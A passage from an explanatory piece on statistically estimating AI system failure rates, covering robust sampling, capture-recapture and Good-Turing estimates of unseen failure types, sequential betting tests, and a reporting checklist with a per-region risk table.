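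The evaluator can use early data, instead of a list of cases, to decide how far to trust the prior. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) studies which items people should label when a model has predicted the answers. Its method considers a range of sampling rules, from sampling by the model's uncertainty to sampling uniformly, and chooses the one with the lowest estimated variance. In theory, with enough data, the result is never worse than either extreme. In a survey about a presidential candidate, uncertainty-based sampling did much worse than uniform sampling when there was little data for estimating the errors, while the robust method was never worse than either.

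Their method also has to allow for wrong error estimates. If the evaluator uses the same estimates to design the sampling and to judge it, trusting them completely will always look best. The researchers therefore minimise the variance under the worst error within a chosen range. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this range, and that a poor choice can lead the evaluator to trust the prior too much or too little.

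### A second team

A second team can draw up its own regions and weights without seeing the first team's. Suppose the first team thinks the system fails on 0.1% of inputs in D and the second thinks it fails on 10%. The 100 tests that the floor guarantees D would probably settle the disagreement, because they have only a 10% chance of producing a failure if the first team is right and are almost certain to produce one if the second is.

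Before any results are in, the evaluator can split the budget equally between the two teams' allocations. Every region then gets at least half of what either team wanted, so the variance is at most twice that of the better plan. This guarantee requires the teams to use the same regions, or the evaluator to divide the inputs finely enough that each smaller region falls within one region on each team's list. Here the variance would be only 3% above the lowest possible.

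Two searches can also help estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, mention this use of capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of failure and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds, so its 20 are perhaps two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five would remain undiscovered.

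The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If some failures are easy to find, both teams will find them, and the overlap will make the search look more complete than it is. Two teams that start from the same incident database or use the same AI model to write attacks may also overlook the same region. A count of failures also doesn't measure risk. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten faults in an obscure menu can affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

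### Failure types that nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate addresses the risk more directly by estimating the chance that the next use shows a new type of failure. The evaluator draws n tests from real use, sorts the failures into types, and divides the number of types that occurred exactly once by n. If 2,000 random tests produce four failures, two of the same type and one each of two other types, the estimated chance that the next use shows a new type is 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

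Suppose a type has probability p. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n tests is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same as p × (1 − p)^n, the chance that the type is missed in all n tests and then appears in the next one. Summed over all types, this means that the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is close to the chance that the next test shows an unseen type. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n.

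A single estimate can still be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common faults. After 50 draws, the Good-Turing estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance of meeting an unseen fault averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true chance in 43% of samples. They call the estimate an upper bound, but this holds only on average.

A bound that holds with high probability is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

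1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 11 percentage points, which is useless for an estimate of 0.1%. When failures are rare, the evaluator can get a tighter limit from a simpler argument. The chance of a new type of failure can't exceed the chance of any failure, which has a 95% upper limit of about 0.46% after four failures in 2,000 tests.

An evaluator who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks good needs a different method. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, base theirs on an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below a limit u. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

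1 + λ × (u − z),

where z is 1 if the test shows a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the fraction of the money at stake. As long as the true chance is u or more, the bet doesn't favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money does reach $20, the evaluator can therefore stop and claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below u.

With λ = 1 and u = 1%, the gambler reaches $20 after 302 tests without a new type of failure, hardly more than the 299 needed when the results are checked only once. But the gambler loses 99% of the money each time a new type appears, and early in testing almost every failure is new. The method therefore averages over many gamblers who start at different times and stake different amounts. The guarantee still holds because the true chance of finding a new type can only fall as testing reveals more types.

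Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. With an AI judge and human checks on some of its labels, this took only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. The method also allows risk-weighted sampling if the evaluator knows the importance weights and caps them, for example by using a defensive mixture.

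None of these estimates works on a list of red-team discoveries, because the attempts don't come from real use. If the list has one entry per type, every type also appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 100%. The estimates also depend on how finely the evaluator divides failures into types, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes in applying the method to coverage of real use. Every failure is new if each counts as its own type, but only the first is new if they all count as one type.

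Small samples make the Good-Turing estimate very coarse. One example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) uses 15 answers to a single question, so the estimate can change only in steps of 1/15, or nearly 7 percentage points. The estimate also doesn't account for severity. An evaluator who is worried about region D should therefore calculate it separately for the random tests there, and recalculate it for each new version of the system.

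### A reporting checklist

The table shows a typical result of the combined plan, assuming the evaluator learns from the logs after testing that 0.5% of use involves uploaded files, where a failure could have a severity of 100. None of the random tests included an uploaded file.

| Region | Usage share | Tests | Failures | Measured failure rate | 95% upper limit | Estimated harm per use | Harm at the upper limit |
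|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.895 | 365 | 0 | 0% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.007 |
| B: security-related coding | 0.08 | 352 | 4 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| C: biology and chemistry | 0.019 | 894 | 18 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| D: long autonomous tasks | 0.001 | 189 | 19 | 10.1% | 14.4% | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Uploaded files | 0.005 | 0 | None | Unknown | 100% | Unknown | 0.5 |

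A report should include:

- The regions, usage shares, severities and risk weights, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them and any later changes. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator redrew a boundary or lowered a severity after seeing where the failures were.

- The number of tests in each region, and how the evaluator chose them. A reader needs to know which came from random draws and which from a search. For the search, the report should describe the team, the methods and the effort, and list the failures separately.

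- An upper limit for every region, including those with no tests. Choi and colleagues point out that, without random sampling or some other assumption, outputs that nobody checked could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Uploaded files could therefore cause up to 0.5 units of harm per use, almost nine times the estimate for all the tested regions together. Running 300 clean tests on them would lower that limit to 0.005. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise recommends documenting the uncertainty that remains, since red-teaming can't guarantee complete coverage.

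- Both raw and reweighted figures. Here, 41 of 1,800 tests failed, a raw rate of 2.3%, but the reweighted failure rate for the tested regions is 0.14%. The report should also give the grader's error rates. If an automatic judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a measured rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of (2.5% − 1%)/(76% − 1%) = 2%. Measuring these error rates takes human labels too. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly.

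- Results under alternative priors. The estimated harm for the tested regions is 0.057 per use. It rises to 0.148 if D's usage share is 1%, and to 0.49 if failures in C and D are ten times as bad as assumed. The report can also show how the allocation itself holds up. *On the Semidefinite Representability of Continuous Quadratic Submodular Minimization* (2025) has a table that could serve as a model, with a row for each set of assumptions and a column for each allocation.

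Hait describes how to give readers a valid interval for whatever usage mix they have in mind. If each of four regions has a 98.75% confidence interval, all four intervals will contain their true values at least 95% of the time. Readers can then combine the intervals using any usage shares and keep that guarantee. The combined interval is wider than one designed for a single mix, at least twice as wide in Hait's simplest case with four equal regions. An evaluator who is sure of the usage shares can report the narrower interval instead, but it won't be valid for readers who disagree about the shares.
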